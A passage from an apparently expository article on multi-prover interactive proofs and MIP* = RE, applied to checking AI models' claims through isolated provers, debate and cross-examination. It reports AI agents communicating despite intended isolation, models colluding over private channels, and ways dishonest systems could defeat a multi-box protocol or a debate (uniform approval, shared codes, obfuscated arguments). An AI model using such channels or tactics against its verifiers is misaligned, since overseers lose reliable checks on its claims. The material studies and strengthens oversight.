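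Matrices cannot approximate these operators, because they would then give a finite-dimensional strategy that wins almost every time, and every finite-dimensional strategy wins at most half the time.

The original, longer route went through another question about operator algebras, which Kirchberg had shown is equivalent to Connes' problem. Fritz, and independently Junge and others, had connected that question to Tsirelson's problem. Goldbring (2021), in *The Connes Embedding Problem*, also describes a shortcut through mathematical logic that he found with Hart. If matrices could imitate every algebra with a trace, a search through formal proofs would give upper bounds on the entangled value of a game. Combined with lower bounds from a search through strategies, these would again solve the halting problem.

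Ji and colleagues did not give an explicit algebra that violates Connes' condition, because they had no description of the perfect commuting strategy. They also left open whether such an algebra can be built from a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. A group is hyperlinear if length-preserving finite matrices can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set are enough. Rădulescu had shown that a group is hyperlinear exactly when the algebra built from it satisfies Connes' condition. In 2021 nobody knew of a non-sofic group, let alone a non-hyperlinear one.

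This changed quickly in 2026. In August OpenAI announced results that included the first construction of a non-sofic group, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Yuen called the group simple and easy to describe. In September Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026), in *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, announced a proof that non-hyperlinear groups exist. In October Gao, Yu and Zhi (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game*, described another game with different values for the two kinds of strategy. Like the magic square, it consists of conditions on whether sums of bits are even or odd. The game's complete description is small enough to generate and store, and the team checked its construction and results in Lean. Ji and colleagues cite both preprints but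 say they are too recent, and too dependent on AI, to survey in detail.

### What honest provers would need

The theorem does not give a way to solve the halting problem. The verifier can write down $G_M$ quickly but cannot compute its value, so it relies on the provers to know that $M$ halts. They can find this out by running $M$, and once it halts, they can play the strategy given in the proof. There is no computable bound on how long they have to wait.

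The verifier can confirm that a program $M$ halts, but provers in this model have no way to prove that it runs forever. If the provers lose the game, $M$ may still halt.

The amount of entanglement the provers need also has no computable bound. Suppose an algorithm could calculate from the text of $M$ a dimension large enough for the provers to win $G_M$ three quarters of the time whenever $M$ halts. One could then decide whether $M$ halts by searching all strategies up to this dimension to sufficient accuracy.

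Even a very simple program can require an impossible amount of entanglement. Ji and colleagues show that if a program halts after $n$ steps, the provers need a shared state at least as large as some constant times $n$ entangled pairs to win the corresponding game more than half the time. A program that counts to $10^{100}$ and stops takes only a few lines, and the verifier's questions are correspondingly short. But honest provers would need on the order of $10^{100}$ entangled pairs, and the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms.

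### Further consequences

The theorem also implies that two entangled provers and one round can verify everything that any polynomial number of entangled provers and rounds can. To convert a larger protocol, one writes a program that searches for a winning strategy and halts if it finds one, then uses the two-prover game to verify that the program halts. This conversion can make the honest provers' work vastly harder, and Ji and colleagues ask for a more direct method.

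Provers that use commuting operators can convince a verifier that a program runs forever, but not that it halts. Lin proved that the resulting class, MIPco, equals coRE, the class of problems whose no-answers a computation can confirm in finite time. Lin showed that the compression steps still work for commuting operators, and replaced the search for strategies with the upper bounds from semidefinite programmes.

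Lin's result also limits the search for more games like the one that answers Tsirelson's problem. Suppose we know that the two values of a game are either equal or more than a constant $c$ apart. If they are equal, we can confirm it by computing lower bounds on one and upper bounds on the other until the bounds are less than $c$ apart, but no general procedure can confirm that they differ, because deciding which case holds is as hard as the halting problem.

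Deciding whether the entangled value is exactly 1 is even harder when the value may also be just below 1. Both the halting problem and its opposite, whether a program runs forever, reduce to this question, so it lies outside both RE and coRE. The gap between 1 and 1/2 keeps MIP* within RE.

Culf and Mastel showed that many familiar NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT and three-colouring, become RE-complete when the provers may share entanglement, even if the verifier's input lists every condition in full. Undecidability therefore also arises in games that were not built to produce it. If the provers share no entanglement, a computer can settle these problems by trying all the assignments.

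Bowen, Chapman, Lubotzky and Vidick used similar methods to refute a conjecture of Aldous and Lyons about random graphs. The conjecture said that finite graphs can approximate every infinite random graph that has the same statistical properties from the viewpoint of each of its vertices. Their proof uses a restricted class of games and defines a game's value using permutations instead of general quantum measurements. As in Tsirelson's problem, the conjecture would have given an algorithm for approximating these values, but they proved that no such algorithm exists.

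## Do the theorems' assumptions hold for AI systems?

Suppose a company wants to check a claim by questioning AI models, with a person or a simple trusted program as the verifier. MIP = NEXP would protect the company from lying models if the models could not communicate during the questioning and the claim were a precise mathematical statement. The honest models would also have to be able to compute the answers the protocol asks for. Otherwise, true claims would fail the check. The theorem does not require the models to think independently of each other, although people who compare the answers of several models usually rely on that independence.

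### Isolation

A language model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers fixed in training), on the text it is given, called its context, and usually on some random numbers. If the verifier starts a new call with an empty context for every question, the answer cannot depend on earlier questions. Two such calls to the same model can play prover 1 and prover 2 in the clause-variable game. Training replaces the step in which the provers meet to agree on a strategy.

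Because of the random numbers, the model may answer the same question differently in two calls, which an oracle never does. This doesn't weaken soundness as long as the random numbers are independent of the verifier's questions. But it can make an honest model fail, since the two calls may answer from different satisfying assignments. To prevent this, the operator can have the model write down one assignment beforehand and include it in both calls.

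Many AI agents keep notes between sessions, use tools, and read and write files, and any of these can carry a bit from one prover to the other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. METR says its data missed a small part of the communication. Even at one bit per message, the verifier would need over a million extra rounds of the eight-clause game to make up for this leak, and the agents could use those rounds to send more messages.

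An operator can test for a leak by sending each model the result of a separate coin toss and asking the first model to name the second one's result. If the models are isolated, the first will be right about 500 times in 1,000 rounds, and it will get more than 550 right in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. A higher score is therefore evidence of a channel. A score near 500 shows only that the models did not use a channel during the test, and dishonest models might wait to use one until later. So the operator has to find and close every place where one call can write and another can read.

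*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what models do with a private channel. Teams of agents, mostly copies of the same model, worked on joint tasks such as dividing up work in a software team or moving patients between hospitals. The agents talked and then acted, and in some runs two of them also had a channel that the others could not see. The paper measured each agent's regret, the amount by which it could have improved its own score by acting differently. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than that of the other agents.

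With ordinary instructions, the private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of 19 models. When the pair was told to maximise its own reward, the channel increased the advantage for 15 of the 19. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, 11 or more would gain about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. So the first result is weak evidence that models collude without being told to, and the second is much stronger evidence that they can collude when told to. Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. In one conversation under ordinary instructions, an agent only suggested that the two avoid picking the same task.

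In a multi-prover proof, even such friendly coordination could void the guarantee. Reading the agents' messages is not a reliable safeguard either. Nakamura and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. With ordinary instructions, the rating rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19 models. Other agents wrote plans to collude but then often acted normally, which the team calls "collusion on paper". Auditing the private channel reduced collusion, but the theorems require the channel to be closed, or at least the verifier to know a limit on what can pass through it.

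### Shared training and shared mistakes

The theorems allow the provers to plan together, so two copies of one model can serve as provers. Even if the copies always make the same mistakes, they can get a false claim accepted in the clause-variable game with probability at most $1-e/3$, because the verifier sends them different questions and checks prover 1's values against the clause.

Asking several models the same question and counting how many agree omits this check. As a game, this procedure has value 1 for every claim, because the provers can settle on an answer beforehand. Agreement is then evidence only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

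In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a shared mistake misleads the verifier whatever its cause.

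To see how much this matters, suppose that two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong in 60% of cases, and that they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are both right on 72% of the questions, and the share of wrong answers among those they agree on is

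$$\frac{0.2\times0.6\times0.6}{0.72+0.2\times0.6\times0.6}\approx 9\%.$$

Larger panels can have the same problem. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If 15 independent models were each right only 70% of the time, a majority would be right 95% of the time.

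Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. An event that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, for people as well as models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The best combination it tested was a mix of leading commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

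Models can also agree with each other more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with each other, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 with the human raters' consensus. The two human raters reached only about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences, so the models may not be wrong in every disputed case. But anyone who saw only the models' agreement would have overestimated how well they matched the people. Agreement can be even less informative when the models talk to each other. In one of the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, belief in a false claim typically grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents who repeated it.

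Votes among models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the most common answer from several independently trained models, and uses the share of models that gave it to decide when to abstain. Such a vote can outperform process reward models, which grade the steps of an argument. According to the paper's analysis, this depends on how weakly correlated the models' errors are. One therefore has to measure the correlation on similar questions with known answers. Even then, the measurement is weak evidence about models that lie on purpose, since they can answer the test questions honestly.

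### Agreement among liars

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes relying on agreement even among systems that may lie. Several superintelligences, AI systems that surpass every human in all cognitive abilities, are kept in separate "boxes". Each tries to prove that it is aligned, in the ordinary sense of the word, and judges the others' proofs without seeing how the others judged. The protocol finds the largest group whose members nearly always agree and accepts that group's majority view as the truth. Negozio argues that isolated and very different systems cannot keep agreeing on lies, and compares them to the students with the flat tyre.

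The proposal comes with a theorem. Honest judges $i$ and $j$ make independent errors with probabilities $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$, both below 1/2, so they agree with probability

$$1-\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j+2\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j>\tfrac12 .$$

The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees with probability exactly 1/2. If there are ten judges and the honest ones err 10% of the time, two honest judges agree on 82% of the items. After 200 items, the protocol then identifies the honest group with about 99% probability.

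However, two liars who approve everything agree 100% of the time. If six of the ten judges do this, they will normally form the largest group, and the protocol will treat their approval as correct. In reply to a similar objection, Negozio argues that systems that cannot communicate can only converge on the truth, because there are infinitely many false definitions of alignment and only one true one. But "approve everything" is simple enough for liars to choose independently. Negozio also assumes that the systems are very different and leaves open how to build them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that building such systems may get harder as models become more accurate.

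The proposal also does not fully isolate the systems, because they can read each other's proofs. Negozio treats any undetected hidden message as one that nobody received, but two systems that share a code could read messages that all the others miss.

### What honest models can compute

Models too weak to play the honest provers do not weaken the guarantee against accepting false claims, because soundness covers every prover strategy. But they fail to convince the verifier of true claims as well as false ones, so a rejection does not show whether the claim is true.

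AI systems cannot carry out the provers' part of the protocol for NEXP in general. If the variables have 100-bit names, a single value of the assignment's multilinear extension is a sum of $2^{100}$ terms. A computer that adds $10^{18}$ terms per second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need about 40,000 years to compute it, and the verifier asks for a huge number of such values. A more capable model could find a shortcut if the assignment had a simple pattern, but not for an arbitrary assignment, because changing any one of its values can change the sum.

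For MIP* = RE, honest provers also need entanglement, which AI models on ordinary computers do not have. A verifier checking such models therefore has to guard only against classical strategies.

Honest models can feasibly prove smaller claims. In the clause-variable game, they need only a satisfying assignment. If they have carried out a long computation, they can prove the result with a doubly efficient proof, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster. *How to Avoid Debate* builds on a doubly efficient proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In their proof, the verifier's running time grows with the input's length and the computation's depth (the number of steps that must follow one another), but only very slowly with the total number of steps.

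One can test whether models are capable enough by running the protocol on claims known to be true and counting how often the models pass. If they make occasional mistakes, the verifier can lower the pass mark slightly and play more rounds.

### Human judgement as a black box

Many claims about AI systems' work depend on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract, where a human expert decides whether each passage is correct. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that the main theorems do not apply in such cases, because we can ask people questions but do not have a circuit that computes their answers.

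Arithmetisation needs the circuit because it evaluates the claim at points other than 0 and 1. Suppose a passage either has (1) or lacks (0) each of two features. A lawyer can assess all four combinations, but no passage has the value 5 for the first feature and 10 for the second.

Complexity theorists model the person as an oracle that every party can query. A theorem relativises if it remains true whatever the oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes Irving and Marshall's team as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and MIP* = RE all rely on arithmetisation, and none relativises.

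Suppose we want to check that a person would answer yes to every question in a list of $2^n$. A computer with polynomial memory can do this by asking the person all the questions, one after another. Suppose a polynomial-time verifier could also check it with the help of provers, putting at most $t$ questions to the person.

1. If the person would always answer yes, honest provers get the claim accepted with probability at least 2/3.
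2. The verifier asks at most $t$ of the $2^n$ questions, so there is some question $z$ that it asks with probability at most $t/2^n$.
3. Now suppose that the person would answer no to $z$ and yes to everything else. The claim is false, but the provers can behave exactly as before. The verifier notices a difference only if it asks $z$, so it still accepts with probability at least $2/3-t/2^n$.

With $n=50$ and a million questions, $t/2^n$ is less than one in a billion, so the protocol is not sound. The argument works for any number of provers, whether or not they can communicate or share entanglement. Debate sets the provers against each other because a prover who wanted the others to lose could point to $z$.

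Irving and Marshall's rule is a heuristic, not a theorem. Unlike an oracle, a person may give different answers to the same question.

The difficulty also arises with claims of ordinary size. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in a 2025 paper on succinct arguments that no interactive proof system relativises for all computations. The difficulty comes from results that depend on every answer. If one bad passage makes a contract of 500 passages unacceptable, a verifier who asks a lawyer about 20 random passages will miss the bad one 96% of the time.

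### One prover and a limited number of questions

Chen, Kalai and Xi show that a single prover can still be enough if the computation or the oracle has a special structure. The first case is an $\varepsilon$-robust computation, whose result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Their simplest protocol for this case works as follows, with a person as the oracle.

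1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the person, together with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the list. This is a short code that commits the prover to the list, because finding another list with the same code would take too long.
3. It uses a cryptographic protocol by Kilian to prove that the computation accepts with the answers in this list.
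4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the person.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 14\%.$$

If fewer are false, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the verifier needs 200 human judgements, whether the full computation uses ten thousand or ten million.

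In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The table compares the protocols and leaves out logarithmic factors in the first row. The soundness error is $2^{-\sigma}$, $D$ is the depth of the computation, and $d$ is the number of stages of questions, where the questions at one stage may depend on the answers at earlier ones.

| What the protocol requires | Dishonest provers it withstands | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
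|---|---|---|---|
| A robust computation | All | On the order of $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | On the order of $dD$ |
| A robust computation | Those limited to polynomial time | On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ | A constant number |
| A low-degree oracle | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | On the order of $\log n$ |

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash, so the first protocol uses checksums instead. At the start, the prover sends a checksum of its list for each stage. Without these checksums, it could wait for the verifier's questions and then choose among several lists that differ in only a few entries.

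For a low-degree oracle $O$, the prover commits to two polynomials, $G$ for its questions and $F$ for the answers. If the prover is honest, $F(z)=O(G(z))$ at every point $z$ of the field. The verifier picks a random point $u$, obtains $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ from the prover, and queries the oracle for $O(G(u))$. If $F$ is not the polynomial $O(G(z))$, then $F(u)$ and $O(G(u))$ almost certainly differ.

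But the oracle has to answer $G(u)$, which is almost never one of the original questions, so a person cannot serve as the oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest using a database such as the web, which one can extend to a polynomial in the same way as the assignment in the protocol for NEXP. Someone the verifier trusts must then compute the extension at $G(u)$. This single query may take a lot of computation, because in general it requires adding up terms for the whole database.

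The usefulness of the protocols for robust computations depends on how many tasks are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume robustness where people are the judges, since people make mistakes and a few mistakes should not change the result. They suggest that taking the majority answer of several people could make other tasks robust.

This would not help with the contract. If five lawyers judge each of the 500 passages, three false answers out of 2,500 can hide a bad passage, so the computation tolerates only two. Then $\varepsilon=2/2{,}500$, and the verifier has to check $2/\varepsilon=2{,}500$ answers, which is all of them. With more lawyers per passage, the number of answers to check falls towards 2,000, which is still four times the number of passages. The method is better suited to a question about a total, such as whether customers would be satisfied with most of a chatbot's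 replies, as long as the result is not close to the threshold. However, the verifier can answer such a simple question without a prover by showing some customers a random sample of the replies. A prover becomes useful when working out what to ask takes a long computation.

Chen, Kalai and Xi have not tested the protocols in practice, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, which excludes tasks that people would not know how to do even with unlimited time.

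### Claims that are already formal

Irving and Marshall's objection does not apply to claims that don't depend on human judgement. Examples are that a program meets a written specification on every input of a given length, that a formal proof is correct, or that a program produced a certain output from certain data. One can write such claims as formulas or circuits, so arithmetisation works on them.

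Many of these tasks do not need a second prover. If an AI model writes a proof in Lean, Lean can check it directly. For the output of a long computation, a doubly efficient proof from one prover is enough. If a proof is too long for the verifier to read, a second, isolated prover is useful for checking it without relying on cryptography to keep a single prover from changing the proof in response to questions.

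A trained neural network is also a formal object, because anyone with its weights can write it as a circuit. If a network that imitates a person's judgements replaces the person, the theorems apply again, but only to the network's verdict, which may differ from the person's.

People still have to write the specification or formal statement and check that it means what they intended, as they do for the Lean proof of MIP\* = RE.

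## Choosing a protocol for several AI provers

Anyone who questions several AI models has to decide whether the models should share a goal or oppose each other, and what each may see. For claims that depend on human judgement, most proposals give the models opposite goals.

The table compares six arrangements. Its last column shows which results relativise and so also cover claims about a person's judgement. "Best play" means each prover does as well as possible for its own side, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

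| Arrangement | What the provers want | What a prover sees | Main assumption | Class | Relativises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated provers | Both want the verifier to accept | Its own questions | No communication | NEXP | No |
| Public debate | Opposite verdicts | Everything | Best play | PSPACE | Yes |
| Refereed game | Opposite verdicts | Its own exchange with the verifier | Best play, private messages | EXP | Not shown: the proof uses arithmetisation |
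| Cross-examination | Opposite verdicts | Everything, but its questioned copies see only the early part | Best play, isolated copies | At least NEXP | Yes |
| Debate with pointers | Opposite verdicts | Everything, through pointers | Best play, unlimited memory | RE | Yes |
| Paid provers | The largest total payment | Its own exchange with the verifier | Provers care about tiny losses | EXP with questions to an NP oracle | Not shown for the whole class |

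### Public debate and private messages

In a public debate, two provers argue before the verifier and see everything that either of them writes. A quantified Boolean formula, from the earlier example of a PSPACE problem, describes such a debate. Take the statement "there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$...", followed by a condition on all the variables. The defender chooses the values after "there is" and the attacker chooses those after "for every". Once every variable has a value, the verifier checks the condition, and the defender wins if it holds. If the statement is true, the defender can win whatever the attacker chooses; otherwise the attacker can win.

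The verifier checks the condition only at zeros and ones, so the condition can include questions to a person. Public debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason a single prover cannot.

The judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which one debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name and the values of the gate and its two inputs. This takes at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits for a circuit of $s$ gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. If the result depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge in any debate must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

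In a refereed game, each prover sees only its own exchange with the verifier. Feige and Kilian proved that such games can settle every problem in EXP, and fast algorithms for zero-sum games show that they can settle no others. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, the class shrinks to PSPACE if the verifier sends each prover only one message and gets one reply. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) describes the proof for EXP as an application of arithmetisation, so that proof does not carry over to claims about a person's judgement.

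The limit of EXP applies to provers that remember their earlier messages. If the provers forget these messages, they act as oracles, and *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) reports that the games can then simulate EXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems that an exponential-time computer can solve with an oracle for NP. This class contains NEXP.

### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters often got away with ambiguous claims. In one example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four. The debater splits the range at 5 and says that two of the primes are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, this is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7. The debater can switch between the two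 meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks.

A single question would settle what "between" means, but some concepts take more text to define than the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues therefore let debaters question earlier copies of each other. The full procedure follows.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes a supporting argument of two to four short claims.
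2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no challenged objections remain, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

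Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask about an earlier statement by its opponent. A copy of the opponent, in the state it was in just after writing that statement, answers. The debater can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it prefers.

### A computation too large to show

Barnes and colleagues explain the advantage with an example of a long computation. Suppose a dishonest debater misstates the result of a computation of $2^{100}$ steps, and a single state of the machine has more bits than the judge can read during the debate.

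If the states were short, the honest debater could ask for the state halfway through the computation. Since the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the honest debater would attack that half and repeat the process within it. But the states are large, and the judge can see only vague descriptions of them. After two rounds, the descriptions at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Each half may look correct under some reading of the middle state, even if no single reading makes both correct.

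With cross-examination, the honest debater can proceed as follows.

1. It works out how a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate would answer the question "What is bit $i$ of the state after step $k$?" The copy has not seen the later exchange, so its answer cannot depend on which half is under attack. The likeliest answers to all these questions define a complete state $S_k$ for every step.
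2. The first of these states is correct and the last is wrong, so for some $j$ the state $S_{j+1}$ does not follow from $S_j$. In each round, the honest debater attacks a half that contains such a step. After 100 rounds, a single step is left.
3. One step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater gives the values from $S_j$ and $S_{j+1}$, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules. If it changes one of them, the honest debater asks early copies about that bit until one gives the original answer, and shows the judge the contradiction.

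Each copy gives the original answer at least half the time, so ten copies are almost certain to produce it.

### From one long computation to NEXP

This example is in EXP, because the computation involves no guessing. Oracle-3-satisfiability again serves as the example for NEXP. The defender claims that some assignment to exponentially many variables meets all $2^m$ conditions. Early copies of the defender are each asked about one variable, and their answers fix an assignment, as prover 2's table does in the clause-variable game. If the claim is false, this assignment violates some condition, which the attacker names, and the judge sees the values of its three variables. If the claim is true, the copies answer from a satisfying assignment, and the attacker cannot name a violated condition.

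In the protocol for MIP = NEXP, the verifier needs polynomials because it has to detect a single violation among $2^m$ conditions without help. In cross-examination, the attacker searches for a violation, so the judge can directly check the condition the attacker picks, even if that means asking a person.

Cross-examination is sound only if the attacker tries to win and plays perfectly, which means finding one bad condition among exponentially many. An attacker who has made a deal with the defender can keep quiet and let a false claim pass. The protocols behind MIP = NEXP protect the verifier even when the isolated provers have agreed to lie together.

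The attacker also has to know how the defender's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume this because the two debaters are copies of each other. If the defender could instead choose an assignment at random, share it with its own copies and hide it from the attacker, the attacker could only guess which condition the assignment violates. An operator should therefore show each debater the random numbers that the other uses.

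Christiano suggested going further with pointers, which refer to data without copying it. To prove that a program halts, the defender commits to a table of unlimited size, with a row for the memory contents at each step. The debaters and the verifier can move a pointer from one cell to the next. If the program never halts, any table that ends in a halt contains an incorrect cell, and the attacker points to it. The verifier compares that cell with the cells it should follow from. So two competing provers can reach RE without entanglement. But a pointer into such a table may be too long to write down, so this is useful only as theory.

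### Provers paid for correct answers

Azar and Micali proposed rational proofs, in which the verifier pays a prover and the prover lies only if it earns more by lying. Take the contract of 500 passages from the last section, in which one bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable. The prover states the share $p$ of passages that a lawyer would approve. The verifier picks one passage at random, asks the lawyer about it and pays

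$$1-(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the lawyer approves and 0 otherwise. If the true share is $q$, the average payment is highest when $p=q$, and any other report costs the prover $(p-q)^2$ on average. A prover who wants the most money therefore reports 1 only if all 500 passages are good, and the lawyer has to read just one.

The weakness is that the incentive is so small. If one passage out of 500 is bad, a prover that reports 1 instead of 499/500 loses only 1/250,000 of the full payment. Such a small difference would hardly affect training.

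A single rational prover can prove everything in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues showed that a team of provers who cannot communicate and want the largest total payment can prove exactly the problems that an exponential-time computer can solve with one batch of questions to an NP oracle. This class contains NEXP and also the problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs. Two provers and five messages are enough. Chen and colleagues' protocol for oracle-3-satisfiability needs neither arithmetisation nor a multilinearity test.

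Their full result allows for provers who respond to exponentially small differences in pay. If a wrong verdict must cost the provers a noticeable amount, at least one over some polynomial, the class consists of the problems that a polynomial-time computer can solve with one batch of questions to an oracle for NEXP. This class still contains NEXP. If the cost must be a fixed amount, *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* reports that the computer may ask only a constant number of questions.

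### Finding the first disagreement

For ordinary computations, honest provers don't need unlimited power. In refereed delegation, several computers run the same program and report the result, and the judge assumes that at least one of them is honest. If two reports differ, the judge asks both computers for the program's state halfway through. If the states match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The judge then repeats the comparison halfway through that half.

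A computation of one million steps takes 20 halvings, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The two computers then agree on the state before one step and disagree on the state after it. The judge runs this step and rejects any computer that got it wrong. To keep the messages short, the computers can send hashes of their states and reveal only the part of the memory that the disputed step uses. With five computers, the judge settles at most four disputes, which take at most 80 halvings in total.

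If every computer reports the same false result, there is no disagreement to find. The method also requires the program to be fixed in advance, so that all honest computers go through the same steps.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument that is too large for anyone to check. Elizabeth Barnes, who played both sides of a physics debate, was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong but could not say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

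Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with counting. Suppose the debaters can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate in large ones. They happen to know the true total for a million small ranges together. The dishonest debater claims 1,000 more than the true total and, at each halving, splits the excess evenly between the two halves. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so it has to choose at random. After 20 halvings, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having reached a range with a wrong count.

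The theorems about debate and PSPACE do not address this problem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would simply count. One reply is to require an argument that an honest debater can work through in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider problems that a model can solve in $T$ steps, some of which require a human judgement. In their protocols, the honest debater needs time on the order of $T\log T$ and can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows.

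In the contract example, the opponent reads all 500 passages and points to the bad one, and the lawyer reads only that passage. Both debaters must be able to predict the lawyer's judgement. The protocols also require reasoning that careful people could check step by step, given enough time. They do not help if the only known argument branches into too many sub-claims for a debater to go through.

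People do not always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a protocol for random judgements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out its steps:

1. The defender states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so neither debater can influence the result alone. The next bit is 1 if this result is no greater than the stated probability.
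3. The attacker may stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The verifier then obtains the same judgement many times and compares the average with that probability.
4. If nobody stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

The protocol needs a constant but impractically large number of repeated judgements. It would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even if errors in the stated probabilities did not grow as they propagated to the final result.

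### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and others proposed in 2025, the prover breaks a claim into sub-claims. The second debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses which estimate to dispute. The soundness proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in these probabilities do not change the conclusion much.

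*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. The second debater can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding a paper that does not support the claim. If the first debater names only 50 papers, the claim can be false with just one of them failing to support it, so the minimum chance falls to 1 in 50.

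For arguments in general, each sub-claim $i$ gets a weight $t_i\ge 0$, such that any set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights, $\rho$, measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes.

1. The first debater splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. The second debater calculates $\rho$. If it is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses.
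3. Otherwise, the second debater picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, and they repeat the procedure with that sub-claim.
4. After $d$ levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left.

If the first debater's answer is wrong, its mistakes at that level have a total weight of at least 1, so the second debater picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, the chance of exposing a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels and $\rho=4$, this chance is at least 1 in 64. Raising it to 99% takes 293 runs, whereas a full check would cover 970,299 sub-claims.

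The second debater never needs to know which sub-claim is false, so obfuscation does not help the first debater. But the first debater must know the answers to all the sub-claims that come up, or it may lose even when its claim is true.

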